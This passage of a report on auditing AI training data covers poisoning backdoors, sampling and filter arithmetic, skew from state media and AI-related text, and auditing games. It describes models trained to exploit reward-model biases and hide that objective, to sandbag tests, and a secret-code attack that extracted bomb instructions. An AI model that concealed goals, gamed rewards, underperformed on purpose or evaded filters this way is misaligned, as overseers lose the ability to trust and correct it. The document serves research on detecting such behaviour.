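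CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the more demanding parts of the service standard, because competition among Chinese developers is cutthroat and they release new models so quickly. Inspections by the Ministry of Public Security give that doubt some support. In December 2026 the ministry's cybersecurity bureau reported on a year of checks on filed models and services, summarised in National Business Daily's *Generative AI Safety Is Our Shared Responsibility* (2026). The bureau found that most operators still focused on preventing their models from producing unacceptable output and lacked verifiable control over how data moved and was used. It called filing an entry procedure rather than proof of safety, and warned that a written policy could count against a company that cannot prove it followed the policy.

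The bureau's findings suggest that many companies would struggle to show an outside auditor where a sample of 4,000 documents came from. But the bureau was describing data handling in general, so its findings do not show that any company misreported a training-data sample.

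## The 250-document poisoning experiment and the limits of random sampling

An auditor can estimate what share of a corpus breaks the rules by checking a few thousand randomly chosen documents, which is all that China's standard requires. Random sampling is much less useful for detecting poisoning, because an attacker may need only a few hundred documents. The best evidence for that number comes from an experiment that the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025.

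### The experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch on ordinary text with a few poisoned documents scattered through it at random. The poisoned documents were meant to create a crude backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt.

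Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount, so the smallest run used 6 billion tokens. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination three times, because results can vary with the random starting point.

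Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. If attackers needed that much, a large corpus's size would protect it, since 0.1% of the example corpus is 100 million documents.

Souly and colleagues scored the backdoor by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the backdoor never worked. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model had more than 20 times as much clean text to dilute the poison, but this made almost no difference. Souly and colleagues point to earlier evidence that larger models learn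 from fewer examples, which could cancel out the dilution.

The researchers then tried a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger, in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than the percentage. The backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text only. It faded at different speeds across the ways they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause. An auditor therefore has some reason to look harder at data from late in a run, because less clean training follows it.

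Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. They increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama models behaved normally and scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so routine testing would probably not have raised suspicion.

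### How far the result carries

The figure of 250 comes from tests of one simple behaviour in fairly small models. DeepSeek-V4's corpus is over 120 times the size of the largest corpus in the experiment, and nobody has published a test at that scale. In its account of the work, Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety guardrails than to make them produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

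There is some direct evidence that complicated behaviours take more data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models to favour a particular politician, but only with users who already held certain extreme views. Under matched conditions, the models learned a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger from fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took much longer to learn. In the runs where they diluted the poison, each model had about 48,000 exposures to poisoned examples, but they chose that number rather than measuring it as a minimum.

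Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since found that planted behaviour can survive clean post-training, although 250 documents had no effect in its tests.

An auditor still has to plan for some number of poisoned documents, and 250 is a reasonable choice. For the gibberish backdoor, the threshold is between 100 and 250, but Souly and colleagues tested no number in between. A more ambitious attack would probably need more documents, which would make it easier to find. The main risk in using 250 is that a much larger model might learn a backdoor from fewer.

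### How much an auditor would have to read

Suppose an auditor reads a randomly chosen fraction f of the corpus. Any one poisoned document escapes the sample with probability 1 − f. If there are k poisoned documents, the chance that all of them escape is approximately

chance of missing every one = (1 − f)ᵏ

The formula is approximate because it treats the k documents as independent draws, but the error is negligible when k is tiny compared with the corpus. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor sets the formula equal to 0.05. With k = 250, f is 1.19%. More simply, f is about 3/k, which is the rule of three rearranged.

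At 1,000 tokens per document, the experiment's 260-billion-token corpus would hold 260 million documents, and the auditor would have to read 3.1 million of them. In the example corpus, the auditor would have to read 1.2 billion, which would take about 2,300 years at one minute each. A sample that size would contain about three poisoned documents on average.

These figures assume that the reader recognises every poisoned document they read. If the reader recognises each one with probability r, the chance of missing them all becomes (1 − rf)ᵏ, and the reader has to read 1/r times as many documents for the same chance of finding one.

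| Share of poisoned documents the reader recognises | Fraction to read | Documents, 260 billion tokens | Documents, example corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2% | 3.1 million | 1.2 billion |
| Half | 2.4% | 6.2 million | 2.4 billion |
| One in ten | 12% | 31 million | 12 billion |

Even the lower rows are optimistic, because they treat each document as an independent chance of detection. Poisoned documents from one attacker are likely to resemble each other, so a reader who misses one may miss them all. If there is a 50% chance that the reader can recognise this attacker's work, even reading the whole corpus gives only a 50% chance of finding it. Some planted data looks harmless even to a reader who knows what to look for.

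The Chinese standard requires people to read a sample of at least 4,000 documents. A sample of 4,000 has a 0.38% chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned documents in the smaller corpus, and a one in 100,000 chance in the example corpus. The standard's software scan covers a tenth of the data, which would include about 25 of the poisoned documents, but the corpus would pass even if the software recognised all 25, because the pass mark is 98%.

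The number of poisoned documents stays the same as the corpus grows, so each time a developer doubles its corpus, the auditor has to read twice as much for the same chance of finding one. The size of the corpus did not matter when the auditor was estimating a percentage.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency chooses sample sizes based on the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to add up to a significant quantity of nuclear material, according to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. For a corpus auditor, the closest equivalent to a "significant quantity" is the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor, so the weaknesses of that estimate carry over into every sample size based on it.

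### Sampling by source risk

A uniform sample is as likely to include a given page from a digitised encyclopedia as one from a forum where anyone can post. The auditor could instead sample more heavily from the sources that an attacker could most easily reach. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text outsiders post on ordinary web pages can reach a pretraining corpus, and suggest flagging pages with open submission forms.

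Suppose the auditor judges that 5 billion documents in the example corpus come from sources of this kind. If all 250 poisoned documents are among them, the auditor needs to read only 1.2% of them, or 60 million documents instead of 1.2 billion. That would still take one person more than a century.

Risk-based sampling works much better on small, self-contained batches. If a developer buys a million documents from a new supplier and 250 of them are poisoned, the auditor needs to read about 12,000, which takes 200 hours. For a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, the largest amount of clean data in the Llama experiment, the auditor would need to read about 1,200, which would take 20 hours. Reading all 100,000 would take less than one working year. Sampling is therefore practical for post-training data that people can read and recognise.

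Plant inspectors have long matched the confidence level to the risk. NAPPO, the regional plant protection body for North America, says inspections commonly use 99% confidence for plants that people will grow and between 80% and 95% for fruit, vegetables or cut flowers. The difference makes sense because a pest on a living plant is more likely to spread. An auditor could likewise ask for 99% confidence on post-training data and accept less on scanned books. Going from 95% to 99% increases the number of documents to read by about half.

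Sampling by source is less reliable if the auditor picks whole websites and reads everything on them. If all 250 documents are on one site, choosing 1.2% of sites gives only a 1.2% chance of finding them, whereas choosing 1.2% of individual documents gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling* manual has a separate method for pests that occur in clusters. For a corpus, the simplest solution is to sample individual documents within each risk group and read a site in full only after one of its pages looks suspicious.

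The auditor should also allow for documents that the developer trains on more than once. Nobody has shown that four exposures to one document have the same effect as four separate documents, but a cautious auditor would sample from the sequence of data the model saw, where a repeated document is more likely to come up.

An attacker may guess how the auditor ranks the sources and use one that ranks as safe. The auditor therefore has to take a smaller random sample from all the other sources, and should not tell the developer in advance which sources will get the most attention. Ranking websites will not help against an insider who can write directly to the corpus, because the insider can attach poisoned text to any source.

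### Scanning every document

Software can check the whole corpus, so no poisoned document is missed because it wasn't sampled. The usefulness of the check then depends on whether the software detects the poisoned documents and how many harmless ones it flags.

False alarms are a serious problem when poison is so rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents, which would be a very good rate, produces 100 million false alarms in the example corpus. For even half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only one in 400 million harmless documents. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) proposes a detector for a related problem, poison in the documents that a chatbot looks up while answering. The paper also concludes that false alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare, and recommends using the detector as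 a first screen before further investigation.

Used like that, even an imperfect classifier saves a lot of reading. Suppose it flags 90% of the 250 poisoned documents and 0.1% of the rest. That would be 225 poisoned documents and 100 million harmless ones, and a reader would have to read about 1.3 million of them for a 95% chance of reaching a poisoned one. This would take about 11 working years, compared with thousands for the unscreened corpus. If a second classifier had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, both would flag about 200 poisoned and 100,000 harmless documents, and the reader would need to read only about 1,500 of those for the same chance. Real classifiers tend to make similar mistakes, so the true number would be between 1,500 and 1.3 million.

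The calculation requires a classifier that recognises this kind of poison, and there may not be one. Banerjee and Aarne list several kinds of disguised poison that they believe no current technique can detect. They think it may be easier to start from a specific bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and search for documents that would teach it, because there may be relatively few catastrophic behaviours.

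There is also a theoretical reason to expect that poisoned documents share something software could detect. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for poisoned training data, argues that an attack can succeed only if some pattern recurs across the poisoned samples, because the model learns from their combined effect. An auditor could search for unusual phrases that recur across unrelated websites, but product names, quotations and song lyrics also recur this way, and the pattern shared by the poisoned samples might be ordinary.

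An AI model can also read the samples. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 randomly chosen conversations from each of their training sets for how concerning they looked. It picked out poisoned examples even when these made up only about 3% of the data, but more of its top-rated items were harmless as the poison became rarer. The models trained on these sets passed simple black-box tests whenever the tester did not know which politician they favoured, so in this case reading the data revealed a loyalty that the tests missed. At 3% poison, however, a random sample of 100 contains about three poisoned items on average. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, only about one in 10,000 such samples would contain any. Lamerton and Roger's experiment is good evidence that a model can recognise some poison, but it provides little evidence about finding poison that rare without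 scanning everything.

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. That advantage grows if the developer keeps the corpus. If someone discovered a trigger phrase a year after release, a text search could find every document containing it without a classifier, but the public would already have been using the model for that year.

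### What a filter does to the attacker's numbers

A developer that deletes everything a classifier flags does not need to know which flags are right. A filter with 90% recall would leave 25 of 250 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed in the experiment. An attacker can respond by planting more, and would need to plant 250/(1 − recall) documents to have 250 left after filtering.

| Filter's recall | Documents the attacker must plant | Share of the example corpus |
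|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,500 | 1 in 40 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

Banerjee and Aarne make this calculation in tokens for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, the size of the example corpus. They assume that 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens in total, must survive filtering. The attacker would need to plant 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the corpus, against a filter that catches 99.9% of poison, and 29 million against one that catches 99%. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, which would raise these totals to 420 million and 42 million but leave the number of documents unchanged.

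Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let through enough poison to compromise a model. This conclusion depends on several assumptions, some of which favour the attacker and some the developer. They assume that the figure of 250 holds for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiment. They also assume that the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document, but a competent attacker would write documents that it tends to miss. Finally, they assume no false positives, which they admit is unrealistic. If a filter wrongly removed 1% of harmless documents, the developer would lose a billion documents from the example corpus, possibly including some of the best material on computer security.

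Their calculation also leaves out the documents the filter removes, which can help the auditor. If an attacker plants 250,000 documents and the filter catches 99.9% of them, 249,750 end up among the removed documents. If the filter also removes 0.1% of harmless documents, about one in 400 documents there is poisoned. An auditor who reads 1,200 of them at random, which takes 20 hours, has a 95% chance of coming across a poisoned one. Even if the filter wrongly removes 5% of harmless documents, reading 60,000 would give the same chance. A developer that deletes the removed documents to save storage loses its best chance of noticing a large attack.

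An attacker who could test documents against a copy of the filter would avoid this, because the filter would remove few of the planted documents. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filters secret and to stop any one employee from changing them alone. An auditor can publish a filter's measured error rates without helping attackers, but publishing its exact rules and thresholds would help the next attacker get past it.

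### Controlling who can write to the corpus

The remaining approach is to make it harder to get poisoned documents into the corpus. Anthropic argues that getting any documents into a training set was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they need.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied that difficulty for ten public datasets, mostly of images, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). The datasets listed web addresses, and the content at an address could change between the day somebody compiled the list and the day a developer downloaded the content. Anyone with $1,000 could have bought enough expired web domains to control at least 0.02% of the images in each dataset. Dataset makers also copied encyclopedias and other publicly editable sites on a predictable schedule, so a well-timed malicious edit could enter the permanent copy even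 if a moderator removed it from the site minutes later.

Both problems have fairly simple remedies. The compiler of a list can publish a hash of each file, so that developers can reject files that have since changed. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets, six added such checks. The checks also reject harmless changes, such as a resized picture, and they miss pages that were already poisoned when the compiler listed them. The dataset maker can counter malicious edits timed to a snapshot by copying pages in random order or waiting long enough for moderators to act.

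Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the company use storage that nobody can overwrite, require more than one person to approve any change to a dataset, and log every filter and transformation. They also recommend a source record for each document, much like those in China's companion standard. These records are much easier to audit than the meaning of the documents. Software can check all 100 billion documents for a missing source or a mismatched hash with hardly any false alarms, and it would flag 250 files that somebody secretly added after collection unless that person could also forge the log. Poisoned documents collected in an ordinary crawl of public pages would pass this check because their source records would be accurate.

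## Value-relevant skew in pretraining text: the alignment pretraining experiment

Source records can expose a file that someone slipped into a corpus, but they do little to reveal skew, because the documents that cause it mostly come from genuine sources and look acceptable individually. The best controlled evidence that skew in pretraining text matters concerns text about AI. Training corpora contain many descriptions of rogue AIs, from HAL 9000 to the deceptive models in research papers, and a model told that it is an AI might behave like them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by measuring how such text changes a model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

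### How Tice and colleagues varied the text

The experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The control was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, trained on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. For the second model, Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to remove text about AI or hostile non-human minds. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the web text, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. The third and fourth models kept all the ordinary text and were also trained on synthetic documents, which added about 1% more data. These documents describe an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI does something harmful in the third model's documents and behaves well in the fourth model's documents.

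Language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots, based on 2,671 test questions. There were about 2,800 documents per question in each direction. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developer's specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the harmful action. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents, to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

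All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by about 270,000 preference comparisons. In a further test, Tice and colleagues trained the control model on 1 billion more tokens at the end of pretraining, half of them from synthetic documents.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | After, told "You are an AI assistant" | After, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
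|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (control) | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Harmful AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Harmful AIs added at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Well-behaved AIs added at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the clearest effect. They also cut the rate from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents. Filtering helped less, although the size of its effect is uncertain. Guessing would score 50%, so the control's 44.7% may partly reflect a small model's difficulty with the format. The control also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position, which pulls the score towards 50% when each question appears in both orders.

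The third model had a lower misalignment rate than the control after post-training, even though its extra documents were all about harmful AIs. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. When such documents came at the end of pretraining, the model's misalignment rate stayed higher than the control's. An auditor who counted stories about rogue AIs in a corpus could not tell from the count whether they had made the model more or less misaligned.

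The content of the documents mattered as well as their timing. Tice and colleagues also tried about 880 million tokens of fiction with friendly AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a loyal AI companion. These stories were much less effective than the documents written around the test scenarios.

The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% when the documents about well-behaved AIs were added throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. Some of the loss may be chance, because Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run per condition.

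The paper lists other limits. Picking one of two actions in a short question is much easier than behaving well through a long task with tools. The models were small and trained in English, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which frontier developers use heavily. The safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception and power-seeking, so they may have left more of the pretraining effect in place than a frontier developer's examples would. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size that had none of the synthetic documents, scored 7.7% with the last prompt in the table, so ordinary training can evidently reach the same result on this test.

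### State media in Chinese web text

Most of the political skew in web text was not planted to influence a model. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced one source of it in China. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these with 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl.

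The comparison scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 according to how many five-word sequences they shared. A score of 0.2 or higher counted as a match, which allowed for advertisements and other clutter on web pages. About 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total) matched, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

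Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so an auditor with a list of state outlets would have missed most of them. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with Russian propaganda in search results, where a blocklist of outlets missed most of the documents that supported a propaganda narrative. The best language model tested scored 0.73 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, and smaller models often mistook a document about a narrative for one that endorsed it.

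Counting by outlet is still a quick way to compare languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media, counting independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, supplied only 0.19% of the English pages but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a large web corpus in 2025.

To test the effect of scripted news, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, additional pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version received scripted news, another received unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third received general web text. All three then received the same English-language post-training. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. The other two kinds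 of text had the same effect, but weaker.

This is good evidence that scripted news can shift a model, but the size of the shift would probably be different in a commercial model. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese, and the new articles came at the end of its pretraining, when text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues also tested commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's institutions and leaders 75% of the time, compared with 53% for questions unrelated to China. Chinese text that the state did not influence could explain part of that gap.

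### Whether post-training washes skew out

An auditor could ignore skew in the pretraining corpus if post-training erased its effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives some evidence that it does. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, and another copy on the same number about harmful ones. Both copies then went through post-training on reasoning, mathematics and code, with no safety training.

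The two models still differed in the expected direction on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but by less than in the original experiment. The difference mostly disappeared on more realistic conversations, and on one test the model trained on documents about harmful AIs behaved better. On tasks that involved taking actions, neither model differed significantly on average from a model that had seen none of the documents. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or may have come too late in training.

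Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few post-training examples can override a great deal of earlier training text. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading runs fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter favoured the cheapest option. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so an auditor who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

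Skew can also survive fine-tuning. In the same experiment, the model kept to the charter as long as the fine-tuning examples gave it no reason to prefer profit. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first train on documents about different specifications. Post-training seems most likely to remove a skew when it directly covers the choices that the skew affects. A developer may well provide such training for deception, but is less likely to do so for a border dispute between two small countries.

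The auditor therefore has to test the finished model on any topic where the corpus is skewed. Training a pair of small models, as in the tests of content filters, would give stronger evidence. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost only about $35,000.

### Choosing a reference distribution

Removing suspect documents works for dangerous content but can backfire for skew, because skew lies in the mix of documents rather than in any single one. Many of the most helpful documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment describe an AI that considers deceiving people and decides against it, so a search for mentions of deception would flag them.

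The auditor needs a reference distribution, meaning the mix of views that the corpus should have contained. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) ran a classifier on a random sample of about 470,000 English documents from the pretraining data of OLMo 3, an open model. It labelled 3.8% as left-leaning and 2.2% as right-leaning, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. The auditor cannot tell whether that ratio is a skew without a reference distribution to compare it with.

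One candidate is the web as crawled. An auditor can measure it, and comparing it with the finished corpus shows what the developer's filters and weights changed. But the crawl already reflects who is able and willing to publish. Li, Haider and colleagues found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The recent jump happened mainly because independent outlets blocked crawlers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, argues that Russian law suppresses one side of some debates, such as those on gay rights, so Russian web text does not show what Russian speakers would freely write. The model's developers filtered Russian text by topic and used official lists of restricted outlets, whereas copying the crawl would have kept the imbalance.

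The second candidate is the developer's published specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Using it holds the company to its own promises, and an auditor can look for text that teaches the opposite. However, a specification describes behaviour and rarely implies a particular mix of documents. It also fails as a standard if the company's own preferences are the problem. If a specification required a model to speak well of its maker, a corpus full of flattering articles would seem acceptable.

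A panel could instead judge what a fair mix would be on each disputed topic. Unlike a rule of equal shares, a panel could take facts into account, so it wouldn't have to ask for half the documents on vaccines to oppose them. Ceron and colleagues also reject equal balance as a goal, because it could mean making room for defences of Nazism. But the panel's answer would depend on its members, and people can disagree even about how to label a document. When two annotators labelled documents' positions on eight policies, their agreement ranged from 0.89 on environmental protection to 0.48 on restrictive financial policy, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

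Each choice is a value judgement, as is China's list of failing content. The crawl is the best reference for showing what the developer changed, and the specification is the best for checking whether the data works against the developer's stated aims. On contested public questions, a panel seems fairest, provided it has members from the opposing sides and sets its target before seeing the results. The auditor should publish the measured share separately from the target, so readers who reject the target can still use the measurement.

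### Sampling within a topic

Suppose the example corpus has 1 million documents about a border dispute, and 70% of them favour one side. To measure that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the auditor rearranges the standard-error formula:

n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01² ≈ 8,067

The auditor needs about 8,000 documents, which one person could read in about 134 hours at one minute each. If a margin of error of three percentage points were acceptable, about 900 documents would be enough.

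Sampling is much better at detecting skew than poison, because skew usually influences a model through a large number of documents. Detecting poison called for reading 1.2 billion documents in the same corpus. A random sample of 4,000 documents from the Chinese part of CulturaX would contain about 66 that match state-coordinated media.

The auditor still has to find the documents on the topic. Only one document in 100,000 is about the border dispute, so a random sample of the corpus would need about 800 million documents to include 8,000 about the dispute. The auditor has to use software to search for the topic first, and a careless search can skew the sample. For example, a search for "Falklands" that left out "Malvinas" would miss much of what Argentines have written about the islands.

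Labelling errors also matter more than sample size. On a test set of news articles, Ceron and colleagues' classifier recognised 59% of left-leaning documents and 75% of right-leaning ones. If 70% of the documents on a topic leaned left and 30% leaned right, and the classifier labelled all those it missed as neutral, about 65% of the documents it labelled left or right would be left-leaning. A larger sample would make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure. People should therefore label part of the sample by hand so that the auditor can correct for the classifier's errors.

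Tice and colleagues' results are also a reason to measure each stage of training separately, because 500 million tokens at the end raised misalignment far more than 5 billion spread throughout. A small, strongly skewed batch used late in training could go unnoticed in an average over the whole corpus.

This depends on choosing the right topics. Elections, territorial disputes, the developer and its competitors, and AI itself are obvious places to start. Asking the model the same questions in several languages, as Waight and colleagues did, is an easy way to find more topics. Even a very large sample would not reveal traits that a model acquires from data that looks neutral to a reader.

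## Post-training data: Anthropic's auditing game and subliminal learning

Post-training datasets are often small enough for an auditor to check every example, at least with the help of software. But reading the examples only exposes the harmful ones if they look harmful, or at least strange. Researchers have tested this by secretly training a model to behave badly and challenging other people, or AI agents, to find out how. They have also found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that shows no sign of it.

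### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe a game in which one group trained a model with a hidden objective and four teams investigated it. The group trained the model to exploit biases in reward models, the separate models that score replies during post-training, and to hide that it was doing so.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The group first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to replies that recommend films, encourage people to vote or include numbers with unnecessary decimal places. The group then used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to make the model act on the biases and conceal its objective.

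Marks and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. AI agents later played the same game many times, which let researchers compare tools. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Searching the training data by meaning rather than exact wording was key to winning, as were interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

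Searching the data helped because an auditor who noticed that the model kept recommending films could search for film recommendations and find a document explaining the behavior. Most real biases would be harder to trace, because they would come from thousands of preference labels and no document would explain them.

The replication gives a reason to check the documents as well as the conversations. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the same documents and then on preference comparisons that favoured biased replies. They left five of the biases out of the comparisons, but the model exploited those too. An auditor who read only the comparisons would have found no examples of those five.

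Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then trained the replica to resist questioning. After that it almost never revealed its objective, even when the questioner already knew what it was. In the original game, 1.2% of results revealed something about the biases when the investigators had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and 11.4% did when they had it continue a description of "the assistant". Neither method worked on the replica. This kind of training can stop a model from revealing its objective, but it doesn't change the documents that taught the model that objective, so an auditor with the data still has that evidence.

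### What access to the data adds

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) compares auditors with different kinds of access. It addresses the risk that customers who can fine-tune a company's models could upload data designed to remove the safeguards. The researchers prepared eight malicious fine-tuned models and five harmless ones. The examples in the malicious datasets looked harmless individually, so they passed the usual content filters. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and rated the model's risk from 0 to 10.

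The ranking score in the table is the chance that a malicious model received a higher rating than a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the auditor could use | Ranking score | Malicious models caught, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| Training data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 0.788 | 20.3% |
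| Training data, questions and a test adapted to the data | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| All tools | 0.811 | 56.2% |

The auditor did far better with only the data than by only questioning the model. The data was especially useful for working out what to ask. For example, one dataset taught the model a secret code. The auditor worked out the code from three examples, asked the model in code how to make a bomb, and got an answer. The original model gave only a confused reply to the same question. An auditor without the data would have had no reason to try the code.

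Extra tools did not always help, partly because they led the auditor to give some harmless models high ratings. Some of these ratings had a basis, since ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The percentages in the last column are rough because the auditor ran only 100 audits of harmless models with each set of tools, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one mistake.

In one of the attacks, 1% of the dataset was harmful. The auditor usually missed the attack when it looked at individual examples, but detected it when other models summarised every part of the dataset for it. Repeating the audit also helped. One auditor with the data and questions caught 5.6% of malicious models without any false alarms, while a second agent that reviewed ten such audits caught 49.4%.

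Lamerton and Roger found that a model can pick out planted conversations in fine-tuning data, but their evidence is only three to seven top-rated conversations per diluted dataset, of which between one and five were planted. Planted conversations also made up between 3% and 12.5% of the datasets, a far higher share than an attacker would need in pretraining data.

Auditors without the data have had mixed results. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent investigated each model without access to its training data. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of its ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many different passages for the suspect model to continue.

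The best tool worked in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less when the model had learned from demonstrations, especially if the model had also been trained to resist questions. Auditors therefore probably benefit most from access to the demonstration data, because testing the model is less likely to reveal what it learned from them.

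*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a game in which a team had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. The team classified one model correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to fine-tune them. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

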